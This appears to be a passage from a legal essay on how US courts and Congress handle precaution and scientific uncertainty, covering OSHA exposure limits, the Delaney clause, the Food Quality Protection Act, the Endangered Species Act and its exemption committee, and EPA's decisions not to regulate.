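In 1989, OSHA tried to move faster by setting limits for 428 substances in one rule, mostly using figures from a private association of industrial hygienists. It estimated that the rule would prevent almost 700 deaths a year. The Eleventh Circuit struck down all the limits in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992). The court allowed OSHA to combine many substances in one rule, but OSHA still had to show a significant risk and a feasible limit for each. For many substances, OSHA had described the possible illnesses without saying how likely they were at existing exposures. It had also applied safety factors without explaining why they were the right size. Most of the 1971 limits came back, and many still apply.

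OSHA's 2016 rule on silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs and causes cancer, shows the kind of record that succeeds in court. OSHA worked on the rule for nearly two decades, calculated the risks of several diseases at the old and new limits, and estimated that the new limit would prevent more than 600 deaths a year. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit rejected every industry objection in *North America's Building Trades Unions v. OSHA*. It sent back to OSHA one issue the unions had raised, about protection for workers whose doctors advise them to avoid the dust.

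### Different words, different records or different judges?

The statutes' wording partly explains why the lead and benzene cases came out differently in 1980. EPA could cite statutory language on a margin of safety and the Administrator's judgment, and OSHA could not. Stevens would probably have had more trouble finding his test in a statute that told OSHA to leave a margin for what scientists do not yet know. But the workplace act still allowed precaution, and Wright did not need a margin-of-safety clause to uphold a lead limit that aimed to stop damage before anyone felt ill.

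The agencies' rulemaking records explain more of the difference in outcomes. The two benzene rules are close to a controlled comparison because they shared a statute, a chemical and a limit of 1 part per million. The main difference was that by 1987 OSHA had better data and was willing to estimate the risk. In 1978 EPA had likewise given a figure for each step in its calculation from lead in a child's blood to lead in the air, so industry could argue only that the figures were wrong. OSHA's first benzene rule gave no figure for the risk. A different court rejected the 428 limits for much the same reason.

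The wording still affected what the record had to contain. EPA had to explain why it thought 1.5 micrograms of lead was low enough, and it could leave a margin for harms nobody had proven. OSHA had to establish that the existing limit was dangerous before changing it. An agency with good evidence can meet either requirement, but the second is much harder to meet with poor evidence. The missing words would probably have helped OSHA most where its evidence was poor.

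Who the judges were mattered most in the benzene case itself. Four justices would have upheld the limit on the same statutory wording and the same record, and Wright, judging by his opinion in *Ethyl*, might well have agreed with them. But he upheld the workplace lead rule under the plurality's test, which he carefully described as the plurality's own view. Although declining review does not amount to approval, the justices who had rejected the benzene limit had two chances to take up his lead decisions, and the Court declined both times.

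## May an agency ignore a risk that is very small when the statute says none is allowed?

In the benzene case, OSHA wanted to regulate a risk it had not shown to be significant. During the 1980s, by contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and EPA wanted to permit some cancer-causing substances whose risks they considered trivial, although Congress had banned them outright. Both agencies relied on the de minimis exception, a power to disregard risks too small to matter, which courts read into many statutes that do not mention it. The name comes from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

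### Trifles and costs

Judge Leventhal gave the exception its modern form in the D.C. Circuit's *Alabama Power Company v. Costle*, decided in December 1979. The Clean Air Act required large new plants in areas with clean air to get a permit before construction. EPA had excused plants that would emit less than 50 tons a year with their pollution controls running. Leventhal found that the act did not authorize this exemption, but he described a narrower power that EPA might use. "Unless Congress has been extraordinarily rigid", he wrote, an agency can probably grant exemptions where regulation would achieve little or nothing. The agency has to show that the matter is trivial.

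Leventhal distinguished this power from a power to weigh costs against benefits. Suppose a permit costs $50,000. EPA may excuse a small boiler that would emit the same few pounds of soot with or without the permit, because requiring it would achieve nothing. But if the permit would keep 40 tons of a plant's soot out of the air each year, EPA needs authority from the particular statute to excuse the plant on the ground that the reduction is not worth the money.

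A few weeks earlier, Leventhal had applied similar reasoning to plastic drink bottles in the D.C. Circuit's *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979). FDA had banned bottles made with acrylonitrile because traces of it pass into the drink. The statute defines a "food additive" as any substance that can be expected to become a component of food, unless experts generally recognize it as safe. Some molecules pass between any two substances in contact, so read literally, the definition could cover almost any container. Leventhal held that FDA may disregard an amount too small to raise any safety concern, and sent the case back to the agency. Nobody had argued that acrylonitrile causes cancer, so the court did not have to address the strictest provision in food law.

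### The Delaney clause and two dyes

That provision is the Delaney clause, named after Representative James Delaney of New York. Congress added one version to the food additives law in 1958 and another to the color additives law in 1960. A third covers animal drugs. Under the color version, FDA must approve, or "list", a dye before anyone may use it. A dye "shall be deemed unsafe, and shall not be listed" if FDA finds that it induces cancer "in man or animal".

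In August 1986 FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied to the skin, although it had concluded that both cause cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated that a user's lifetime cancer risk was at most 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. FDA admitted that the clause, read literally, prohibited both dyes, but claimed inherent power to disregard any lifetime risk below 1 in a million.

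If all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had used the dyes, the expected number of cancers over their lifetimes would have been

240,000,000 ÷ 19,000,000,000 ≈ 0.01 for the orange dye

240,000,000 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 27 for the red dye

and FDA's general cutoff would have allowed up to 240 for each dye. These are upper limits, because the panel had chosen assumptions that exaggerate the risk. The true figure for both dyes may well have been zero.

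Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued but did not dispute that the risks were tiny. In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), Judge Williams agreed that they were. He compared a risk of 1 in a million to eating, every 250 days, one peanut with the permitted level of a natural mold toxin, or to spending 17 hours a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger than in Washington. The red dye carried a ninth of that risk. He wrote that if the statute had contained an exception for trivial (de minimis) risks, this would have been a case for using it.

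He nevertheless held, "with some reluctance", that the clause contained no exception for very small risks. If FDA finds that a dye induces cancer, the clause requires it to refuse to list the dye. FDA has discretion over which tests are appropriate and what they prove, but none once it has made that finding. The adjacent provision, which covers all other hazards, requires FDA to consider probable exposure, cumulative effects and other factors. Since Congress had allowed that flexibility for other hazards, its absence for carcinogens looked deliberate.

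The bill's history made an exception even harder to infer. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for FDA, told a House committee in 1960 that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, so officials had no basis for exercising discretion. Other witnesses disagreed. Some proposed letting the Secretary permit a minute amount if scientists concluded that it was probably harmless, which is close to what FDA did in 1986. The committee rejected these proposals because they would weaken the clause. Flemming also said that if scientists learned to set safe doses, his department would ask Congress for the authority to set them.

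Williams could see why Congress might have wanted such a strict rule. Many people were frightened of cancer, and members of Congress thought losing a few shades of lipstick would matter little. Delaney had said that colors have no value except "so-called eye appeal". A mistaken ban would therefore do little harm, and Congress could correct it.

FDA published a second argument only after the lawsuit began. It claimed that a substance does not "induce cancer" under the clause if the risk is trivial. Williams replied that Congress knew scientists tested animals at high doses, and that FDA could not disregard the animals' tumors because the risk to humans was small. He distinguished a 1984 Sixth Circuit decision, which had let FDA approve Green No. 5 despite a carcinogenic impurity, because tests had not shown that the dye as a whole caused cancer. An agency may thus ignore a trivial risk when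 deciding whether the clause applies, if the wording allows it, but not after making the finding that triggers the ban.

The cosmetics industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government had also lost, but the Justice Department's brief, *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988), advised the Court not to take it, partly because agencies were still working out their position and partly because the food additive clause might mean something different. The Court declined to hear the case.

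### Pesticides in raisins

EPA tested the food additive clause on pesticides the same year. For raw crops, EPA could set a limit, called a tolerance, after weighing a pesticide's benefits against its risks. Processed food could contain the same pesticide up to the raw limit, even if the pesticide caused cancer. But if processing concentrated the residue above that limit, the pesticide counted as a food additive and the Delaney clause applied.

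Suppose the limit for a pesticide on grapes is 5 parts per million. Drying removes water, so raisins made from those grapes might contain 12 parts per million. If the pesticide causes cancer, EPA cannot approve it for the raisins. Yet a pesticide that is ten times as potent a carcinogen remains legal if its residue in raisins stays at 5. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) called this kind of result the Delaney paradox.

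In October 1988 EPA classed four pesticides, benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, as carcinogens but kept the regulations that allowed them in processed foods, including benomyl in raisins, because it considered the risk de minimis. In the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992), Judge Schroeder set the decision aside, largely for the reasons Williams had given. EPA argued that Congress had not been thinking of pesticides in 1958. She pointed out that Delaney, who wanted the door "slammed shut and locked", had proposed his clause partly because FDA had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food.

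EPA had a better historical argument than this suggests. The Justice Department had quoted a 1958 Senate report stating that the food additive bill meant the same with or without the clause, and that FDA agreed. The Ninth Circuit's opinion does not discuss that report. An exception would still have been hard to justify, because the clause says that "no additive" found to induce cancer shall be deemed safe, and EPA conceded that agencies had applied it literally for thirty years. Schroeder acknowledged that EPA's system might be more enlightened than the one Congress had enacted, but left any change to Congress.

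The Supreme Court declined to hear this case too, in February 1993. EPA officials thought the ruling might lead to bans on at least 32 pesticides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* (1993). The ruling could also have affected fresh produce, because EPA's policy was to cancel the raw-food limit for any pesticide it could not approve in processed food. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that EPA had proposed to revoke the processed-food approvals in the case but had not yet revoked the matching raw-food limits. Farmers and food processors wanted Congress to allow negligible risks, while environmental groups hoped for stricter enforcement, the same article reported.

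### What Congress put in place of the ban

President Clinton signed the Food Quality Protection Act in August 1996, after both houses had passed it with no recorded votes against it. The act removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and applied one standard to raw and processed food. Under that standard, a residue is safe if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure", which includes exposure through food, through drinking water and around the home. Cross, in *The Consequences of Consensus*, called the new standard perhaps the act's most striking provision, though he considered parts of the act dangerous compromises.

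Regulators already used "reasonable certainty of no harm" as the ordinary test for food additives that do not cause cancer. Congress extended it to carcinogens, and the House committee wrote in its report that it expected EPA to allow a lifetime risk of no more than about 1 in a million for a carcinogen with no known threshold. That was close to the policy the Ninth Circuit had struck down. For raw crops, however, the new law was stricter than the old in one respect, because EPA could generally no longer justify a risky residue by the pesticide's benefits to farmers.

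Congress also added protection for children. In 1993 a National Research Council committee had reported that infants and children can be more sensitive to pesticides than adults and eat more of certain foods for their weight. The act therefore requires an extra tenfold margin of safety to allow for harm before and after birth and for gaps in the data. Suppose that animals show no effect at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. EPA customarily divides by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The additional factor brings the acceptable dose down to

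10 ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day

EPA may use a different margin only if "reliable data" show that it will be safe for infants and children. Missing data therefore count in favor of the stricter limit, which became important in the long litigation over the insecticide chlorpyrifos.

### Red No. 3

The 1996 act left the Delaney clause in force for dyes, other food additives and animal drugs. According to the Pink Sheet's *FDA May Apply De Minimis Concept to Review Ten Color Additives*, FDA's commissioner had claimed de minimis discretion in 1985 for ten dyes, including Red No. 3, which colors some candies and cherries. The D.C. Circuit declined to rule on Red No. 3 in 1987. Rats that ate the dye had developed tumors, but FDA was still investigating whether the dye caused them only indirectly, by disturbing the thyroid gland, in which case low doses might be harmless.

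In 1990 FDA ended the use of Red No. 3 in cosmetics because of the rat tumors but left in place its 1969 approval for food and swallowed medicines (Mondaq, *In Waning Days of the Current Administration, FDA Announces Red No. 3*). The Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups petitioned FDA in 2022 to apply the clause to food. On January 15, 2025, FDA announced that it was revoking the approval "as a matter of law" (FDA, 2025).

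FDA stated that the hormonal mechanism by which the dye caused tumors in male rats does not occur in humans, and that people typically consume much less of the dye than those rats did, according to Food Engineering's *FDA Bans Use of Red No. 3 Food Dye*. It did not claim that the dye had hurt anyone. Its order in the Federal Register gave food companies until January 15, 2027, and drug companies until January 18, 2028, to comply. DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3* (2025) noted that at least one more petition against color additives under the clause was pending at the time.

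### Do absolute bans backfire?

Critics of the clause argue that it can make people less safe. Williams gave the example of a cosmetics company that is barred from using a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer and switches to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of fatal poisoning. The switch is legal because the clause covers only cancer. William Reilly, who headed EPA when it lost the pesticide case, warned that more harmful pesticides could replace those the ruling removed. The objection is sound in principle, but Williams's dyes were hypothetical and Reilly was describing what might happen. Neither appeals court identified a replacement that had proved more dangerous.

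The ban also covers more substances as science improves, whether or not anyone is in greater danger. The cosmetics industry told the D.C. Circuit that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 by 1978, along with more than 500 substances that cause cancer in animals. Chemists could also detect smaller traces. During the *Monsanto* litigation alone, the smallest detectable amount of acrylonitrile fell from 10 parts per billion to 0.1. A rule that may have seemed to impose little burden in 1958 could therefore reach much of the food supply a generation later.

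Defenders of the clause can answer that an exception for small risks leads to disputes over how small each risk is. FDA's estimate for Red No. 19 was one-ninth of its cutoff, so assumptions that raised the estimate tenfold would have put the dye above it. Estimates can differ by far more than that, as they did for benzene. Manufacturers usually have the most money to spend on such disputes, and the agency has to repeat the work for every substance. Under the clause, FDA needs only to show that a substance causes cancer in a suitable test.

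The history of the clause supports this defense only in part. Once an agency had made the finding, the lawsuits were simple, and the challengers won both without disputing any risk estimates. But the agencies could still delay the finding or decline to act on it, and an official who thinks a ban is pointless has little reason to hurry toward a finding that requires one. Congress had allowed existing dyes to stay on the market for two and a half years after 1960, with extensions, while companies tested them. FDA was still extending that period for three of them in 1987. It took 35 years to extend its conclusion about Red No. 3 in cosmetics to food.

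The defense is strongest where a mistaken ban does little harm, as Congress believed was true of lipstick colors. It is much weaker for pesticides, where a ban can affect harvests and push farmers toward other chemicals. The 1996 act gave up the certainty of a ban for pesticides but kept some of the protection against endless argument by requiring the tenfold margin unless reliable data justify another. Congress could have made a similar change for dyes. Williams wrote in 1987 that the time to ask Congress for relief "may well have arrived", but the color clause still had no exception for trivial risks when FDA applied it to Red No. 3.

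## Will courts enforce an absolute command whatever it costs?

When courts refused to read an exception for trivial risks into the Delaney clause, the immediate result was the loss of two cosmetic dyes and some pesticide approvals. The Supreme Court had already enforced an equally absolute command at much greater cost in 1978, when it protected a three-inch fish by stopping a nearly finished dam on which Congress had spent more than $100 million.

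### The dam and the snail darter

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that builds dams and sells electricity, began work on the Tellico Dam in 1967. It wanted the reservoir to attract development to a poor part of Tennessee, control floods and add enough power to heat 20,000 homes. In August 1973, with the project about half finished, zoologist David Etnier found an unknown species of perch, the snail darter, in the stretch of river the reservoir would flood.

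Congress passed the Endangered Species Act four months later. Section 7 required every federal agency to "insure" that "actions authorized, funded, or carried out" by the agency would not jeopardize an endangered species or destroy its critical habitat. In 1975 the Secretary of the Interior listed the fish as endangered and found that the reservoir would destroy the only place it was known to live.

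Local conservationists sued. The trial judge agreed that the dam would probably wipe out the fish, but he refused to stop a project that was 80 percent complete, because about $53 million of the $78 million already spent would be lost. The appeals court reversed him and issued an injunction, an order to halt the work. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that injunction by six votes to three, even though by then TVA had little left to do except close the gates.

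Chief Justice Burger thought section 7 could hardly be plainer. TVA could not close the gates without "carrying out" an action, and closing them would not "insure" the survival of the fish. The drafting history supported this reading. A 1966 law had required agencies to protect habitat only "insofar as is practicable". The Senate's 1973 bill contained a similar qualification, but House and Senate negotiators chose the House's unqualified wording.

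Burger also declined to weigh the money against the fish, writing that a court could not balance $100 million against a value that Congress had declared incalculable, and had no authority to try. A House committee had called the value of wild species "incalculable" because a plant or animal might hold an undiscovered cure. Burger took the phrase "institutionalized caution" from the same committee's explanation of the bill. TVA also pointed out that Congress had kept funding the dam after learning about the fish, and that the spending committees had written that the act did not apply. Burger answered that committee reports are not statutes, and that courts do not infer the repeal of a law from a lump sum in a budget.

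The caution in *Hill* concerned what a species might be worth. The case is strong authority for ignoring cost, but it offers little help when the harm is in doubt, because TVA no longer denied that the reservoir would destroy the fish or its habitat.

Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, thought the result absurd. He read "actions" to mean only those that an agency is still deciding whether to take. On the majority's reading, he warned, a newly discovered water spider or amoeba could shut down any federal installation in the country, including dams that had been running for decades. Burger replied that Powell's reading would make the words "carried out" redundant, since every future action still needs authorization or funding. Burger seems right about the text. Powell's stronger argument was that nobody in Congress had discussed nearly finished projects in 1973. Justice Rehnquist dissented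 separately, arguing that the trial judge could find a violation and still refuse an injunction.

### Congress changes its mind

Powell had "little doubt" that Congress would amend the act, and it did so within five months. Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, which journalists and lawyers call the God Squad. This panel of senior officials can exempt a project even if a species will die out as a result. Mondaq's *Invoking The "God Squad" In A National Energy Emergency* (2026) sets out the ordinary procedure. Wildlife experts must first find that the project jeopardizes a species, and the Interior Secretary must hold a hearing and write a report. The committee then considers whether reasonable alternatives exist, whether the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of the alternatives, and whether the project matters to the region or the nation. An exemption needs five votes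 and comes with measures to limit the damage.

Tellico was one of the committee's first cases, and in January 1979 the members unanimously refused to exempt the dam. Charles Schultze, the President's chief economic adviser and a member of the committee, observed that even the cost of finishing the dam exceeded its benefits. The committee had weighed costs against benefits, which the Court had refused to do, and it decided in favor of the fish largely because it ignored the money already spent.

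EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter* recounts that Senator Howard Baker and other Tennessee lawmakers then obtained legislation exempting the dam. Burger had refused to infer an exemption from TVA's budget, so the dam's supporters attached an explicit one to a spending bill, which President Carter signed in September 1979. TVA closed the gates that November. The fish survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers and later found more elsewhere. The government downgraded it from endangered to threatened in 1984 (Kaplowitz, 2013) and removed it from the list in 2022.

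The courts enforced the absolute text until its consequences became visible and Congress overrode it. The act's supporters gained fifteen months' delay and a public decision on whether the dam was worth losing a species, neither of which they would have had if the judges had read in an exception for expensive projects. The Delaney clause still applies to dyes, perhaps because banning a color has never caused as much embarrassment as leaving a finished dam unused.

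### A narrower duty and fewer automatic injunctions

The Supreme Court narrowed section 7 in *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2007). Under the Clean Water Act, EPA "shall" hand over water pollution permitting to any state that meets nine criteria. Arizona met them, but conservation groups argued that EPA also had to insure that the transfer would not jeopardize any species, since federal wildlife officials would no longer review each permit.

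Justice Alito, writing for five justices, held that section 7 covers only actions over which an agency has discretion. A broader reading, he reasoned, would add a tenth criterion to the Clean Water Act's nine and so partly repeal that act by implication. He relied on an Interior Department regulation that limited section 7 in the same way. He distinguished *Hill* on the ground that Congress had paid for the Tellico Dam but had never ordered TVA to operate it. Four dissenters answered that section 7 contains no such limit and that the *Hill* Court had found no exceptions in it. In *Hill*, the Court had refused to infer that TVA's appropriations partly repealed section 7, but here it used the same presumption against implied repeal to limit section 7. A drafter who writes an absolute command should therefore expect courts not to apply it where another law leaves the agency no choice, unless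 the new statute explicitly resolves the conflict.

Even in *Hill*, Burger wrote that a judge is not "mechanically obligated" to issue an injunction for every violation. The Court built on this in *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982). The Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico without a water pollution permit, and the Court held that the trial judge could let the training continue while the Navy applied for one. It distinguished *Hill* because only an injunction could have saved the snail darter. In *Cottonwood Environmental Law Center v. U.S. Forest Service* (2015), the Ninth Circuit stopped presuming irreparable harm in Endangered Species Act cases and required the people suing to show that it is likely. Once they do, a judge still may not decide that the project is worth more than the species.

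### The right whale and the benefit of the doubt

In 1979, the year of the Tellico rider, Congress also softened section 7 itself. The section had required agencies to insure that their actions "do not jeopardize" a species. Now they had to insure only that an action "is not likely to" do so, using "the best scientific and commercial data available". The bill's negotiators wrote in their report that the new language "continues to give the benefit of the doubt to the species". That phrase was not in the law, but the National Marine Fisheries Service, which manages ocean fisheries and protects marine mammals, put the idea into its handbook and relied on it for years.

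The D.C. Circuit rejected it in a dispute over lobster fishing. About 368 North Atlantic right whales remained, down from almost 500 in 2011, and most deaths came from ship strikes or entanglement in fishing gear. The National Marine Fisheries Service had to write a biological opinion, a formal assessment of whether the fishery was likely to jeopardize the species. From 2010 to 2018 it had records of only two whales that had died, or probably would die, in gear known to be American, but it estimated that the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade, roughly twenty times the documented rate.

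The Service filled the gap with several assumptions. Researchers could not trace most entanglements to a country. They thought that fewer than half of the carcasses are found, and the Service inferred that entanglement caused a disproportionate share of the unseen deaths. It then assigned half of the untraced and half of the unseen deaths to American fisheries, although most of the traceable deaths had occurred in Canada. If 40 whales die in gear that nobody can trace, for example, an even split attributes 20 of the deaths to American fisheries, while assigning them a quarter would attribute 10. Where the data allowed a range of values, the Service generally chose the one that implied more danger to the whale. It admitted that its projections "very likely overestimate" the chance of decline.

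The Service still found no jeopardy, but only because it planned to reduce entanglements to nearly zero by 2030. The first set of restrictions included closing a large area of the Gulf of Maine to ordinary lobster gear from October through January. The Service expected the full set to cost lobstermen $50 million to $90 million over six years.

Ginsburg (2023), in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, held that the Service could not resolve doubts in the whale's favor. He wrote that "likely" means more likely than not, and that the best available data are not the most pessimistic data. The Service had told the public that Congress required it to favor the whale, but its only authority was the half-sentence in the 1979 report, and Congress does not vote on the reports that accompany bills. In court the Service argued instead that the statute's silence about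 uncertainty left the choice to the agency. Ginsburg rejected that argument and added that the Service had taken the opposite position in 2019 without explaining the change.

He contrasted section 7 with the Clean Air Act's "adequate margin of safety", and wrote that when Congress wants an agency to apply a precautionary principle, "it says so". Three years later he wrote the *Kentucky* decision, which upheld EPA's soot limit under that phrase. The two cases also differed in their records, but they offer about as close a comparison as one can get of how the same judge reads a statute with a precaution mandate of this kind in its text and one without.

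The case for requiring textual authority is strong. A presumption that operates at every step can turn two known deaths into 46 without anyone openly deciding how much caution is worth its cost, and Ginsburg pointed out that closing a fishery has worst cases of its own. But he went further, writing that the Service must disregard an effect if it has no way to make a reasoned prediction about it. He drew this rule from the Service's own regulations, which counted only effects "reasonably certain to occur", so the agency could in principle change it. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the word "insure", which Congress kept in 1979. If the chance that a fishery will doom a species is somewhere between 20 and 70 percent, and nobody can say where, an agency that allows the fishing has hardly insured that jeopardy is unlikely.

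The decision is also in some tension with the benzene case, where three justices thought OSHA could err on the side of overprotection under a statute calling for "the best available evidence". Their view did not bind the D.C. Circuit, but it shows that such wording can be read to allow some cautious assumptions.

The whale decision seems to leave the Service free to use predictive models to assess jeopardy, although *Turning Tides*, a law review note, argues that it doesn't. The court expected the Service to make scientifically defensible predictions in most cases and promised to defer to them, but it objected to a general rule for choosing the more alarming figure.

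The ruling had little immediate effect. The court canceled the biological opinion for the two fisheries but left the fishing restrictions in place while the Service reconsidered them. In a December 2022 spending law, Congress had already deemed those restrictions sufficient protection until the end of 2028. As with Tellico, Congress used a spending law to settle a dispute between a local industry and an endangered animal.

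After this decision, the safest course for drafters is to write the benefit of the doubt into the statute itself, because a committee report will not supply it. The wording also has to apply to the right step in the agency's decision. A law could require the agency to publish its best estimate and the plausible range, then authorize it to act on a more protective figure within that range. This would separate the scientific finding from the policy choice; Ginsburg accused the Service of mixing the two. The law should also state what happens when no estimate is possible. Otherwise, a court may decide that an effect nobody can predict does not count.

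Congress may move the other way on wildlife. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would define what counts as the best available data and require agencies to apply it without "policy-driven bias", according to Legal 500's *Permitting Reform Bill Would Amend ESA* (2026).

### The exemption committee returns

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Endangered Species Committee to meet at least quarterly, but it did not meet that year. On March 31, 2026, at its first meeting in more than three decades, it exempted oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, CBS News reported in *Trump administration exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf*. This was the committee's fourth vote and its third exemption. The affected animals include the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf and numbers about 50.

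The committee granted the exemption under section 7(j), which nobody had tried to use before. Under that section the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary for national security, so Congress had written an absolute command into the exemption process as well. The meeting lasted 17 minutes, compared with days of deliberation in earlier cases, according to the Texas Observer's *How Trump’s ‘God Squad’ Could Devastate Endangered Species Along Texas’ Gulf Coast* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that environmental lawsuits threatened oil production during a war with Iran, while critics replied that drilling had continued despite the lawsuits. When the House debated the act in 1973, Representative John Dingell gave an example of how strict section 7 would be. The Air Force was bombing near whooping cranes on the Texas coast, and he said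 the Secretary of Defense would now have to protect them. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*, lists whooping cranes among the Gulf species in her account of the exemption.

The exemption soon affected other litigation. *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026) reported that in June a federal judge dismissed as moot a challenge to the government's 2025 assessment of Gulf drilling. In November the federal trial court in Washington dismissed three lawsuits against the exemption itself, holding that only appeals courts may hear them. The court did not decide whether Hegseth's finding was justified.

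Environmental groups also filed petitions in the appeals courts but withdrew them after the cases were consolidated in the Fifth Circuit. According to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026), the remaining petitioners are oil and gas interests, and the question is whether the committee may condition an exemption on measures to reduce the harm to wildlife. The court scheduled argument for January 6, 2027.

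## Can an agency refuse to act because the science is uncertain?

In most of the disputes so far, an agency acted on incomplete evidence and somebody sued to stop it. An agency that does not want to regulate can also cite incomplete evidence, and then the people who want protection have to sue. Judge Wright conceded in *Ethyl* that his court might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead in gasoline. Whether judges will accept inaction depends largely on what the statute requires an undecided agency to do.

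### The pollutant EPA did not plan to list

In the mid-1970s EPA wanted to control lead by regulating gasoline rather than by setting a limit on lead in outdoor air. Under section 108 of the Clean Air Act, the Administrator "shall" list each pollutant that in his judgment had an adverse effect on health or welfare and that came from numerous or diverse sources. EPA conceded that lead met both conditions, which would have been hard to deny because it was defending its gasoline rule in *Ethyl* at about the same time. But the section also described the listed pollutants as those "for which he plans to issue air quality criteria". EPA argued that it had no such plans for lead and therefore did not have to list it.

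Judge Smith rejected this argument in the Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Train* (1976). He admitted that the wording was "somewhat ambiguous", but reasoned that if listing depended on the Administrator's plans, the word "shall" would have no effect and the Administrator could avoid all the deadlines that follow a listing. Smith concluded that the phrase about plans applied only to the first list, due in early 1971. He also relied on a Senate report that named lead among the pollutants for which the committee expected criteria within 13 months. A court today might give that report less weight, but the argument from "shall" and the deadlines does not depend on it.

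In a footnote, Smith called it "irrelevant" that the science might make a lead standard hard to set. The Senate committee had known about the gaps in the science and expected EPA to use the best information it had. EPA produced a standard two years later.

Because of EPA's concession, Smith did not have to decide what happens when an Administrator declines to form any judgment about harm. That is the obvious way to avoid a duty that applies only after a finding.

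### Declining to make a finding

EPA tried to use scientific uncertainty as a reason not to regulate greenhouse gases. Section 202 of the Clean Air Act requires emission standards for new cars if, in the Administrator's judgment, their emissions contribute to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare, wording Congress adopted in 1977. A group of private organizations petitioned EPA to regulate four greenhouse gases under this section. EPA refused in 2003, saying that it had no authority over climate change and that, even if it did, regulation would be unwise while the link between the gases and rising temperatures was not firmly established.

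In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), Justice Stevens, writing for five justices, held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. EPA had justified waiting to regulate them by citing voluntary programs, the President's negotiations with developing countries, and its dislike of a piecemeal approach. Stevens wrote that the word "judgment" is "not a roving license to ignore the statutory text". The Administrator has to judge whether the gases contribute to dangerous pollution, and EPA's reasons were unrelated to that question.

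Stevens treated scientific doubt separately because it is relevant to whether EPA can make the finding. EPA may decline to decide if the uncertainty is "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment", but it has to say so. EPA had written only that it did not consider standards "effective or appropriate" at that time. Stevens thought that a preference for waiting because of some "residual uncertainty" was irrelevant, since the statutory question is whether EPA knows enough to make the finding.

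Justice Scalia, writing for the four U.S. Supreme Court dissenters, objected that the majority had no basis in text or precedent for accepting only profound uncertainty as a reason to postpone a judgment. He was willing to assume that an Administrator with no reasonable basis for waiting must decide. He had a point about the text, because section 202 does not specify when the Administrator must form a judgment. But if any sensible policy reason were enough to postpone the finding, an agency could put off the mandatory duty indefinitely, which Judge Smith had refused to allow with lead.

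The majority did not, however, order EPA to find a danger, and it did not decide whether policy concerns could influence what EPA does after finding one. It also left EPA "significant latitude" over the timing and content of its rules. EPA had to give reasons based on the statute because it had answered a petition, so an agency that never answers is a different case.

EPA found in December 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012 in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA*, again holding that the Clean Air Act does not require EPA to wait for certainty.

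EPA repealed that finding in February 2026. Its 2025 proposal included scientific arguments against the finding, but the final rule dropped them and rested mainly on the claim that the Clean Air Act gives EPA no authority to regulate car emissions to address climate change. A court could therefore uphold or strike down the repeal without considering how much doubt would justify withdrawing a finding. Health groups, environmental groups and some states have challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit, where the case still appeared to be pending in early October.

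### Acid rain and the missing number

In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), EPA persuaded the D.C. Circuit that it knew too little to act. The case concerned secondary air quality standards, which protect crops, water, wildlife and other parts of "public welfare". EPA's secondary standards for nitrogen and sulfur oxides dated from 1971 and protected plants from direct contact with the gases. Everyone in the case, including EPA, agreed that these standards did not protect lakes and streams from acid rain.

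The same amount of acid does much more damage in some places than in others. Limestone streams in Pennsylvania neutralize it, while some lakes in the Adirondacks become uninhabitable for fish. EPA divided the country into 84 regions and devised an index linking air pollution to the expected harm to water in each one. But it lacked much of the data the index required. Acid that falls without rain may account for up to 60 percent of the total, and EPA had no good way to measure it. Few measurements existed for sensitive waters in the western mountains. In 2012 EPA decided not to set a new standard yet and started a field program to collect more data.

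Suppose a region's lakes can absorb either 5 or 50 units of acid a year, and EPA does not know which. A standard based on 5 may be ten times too strict, and one based on 50 may fail to protect the lakes. Either mistake would break the law, because secondary standards, like primary ones, must be "requisite". Facing actual gaps of this kind, EPA concluded that it had "no reasoned way to choose".

The Center for Biological Diversity argued that EPA could not keep standards it knew to be inadequate. Senior Judge Randolph answered that a standard that EPA could not justify would itself be arbitrary, and that Congress cannot have required EPA to issue a rule that would immediately violate the act. He accepted *Ethyl*'s view that EPA may, and sometimes must, act without certainty, but wrote that "action infected by enough uncertainty cannot be called reasoned". He deferred to EPA on legal questions,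 a practice *Loper Bright* has since ended, but said he would have agreed with EPA's reading anyway.

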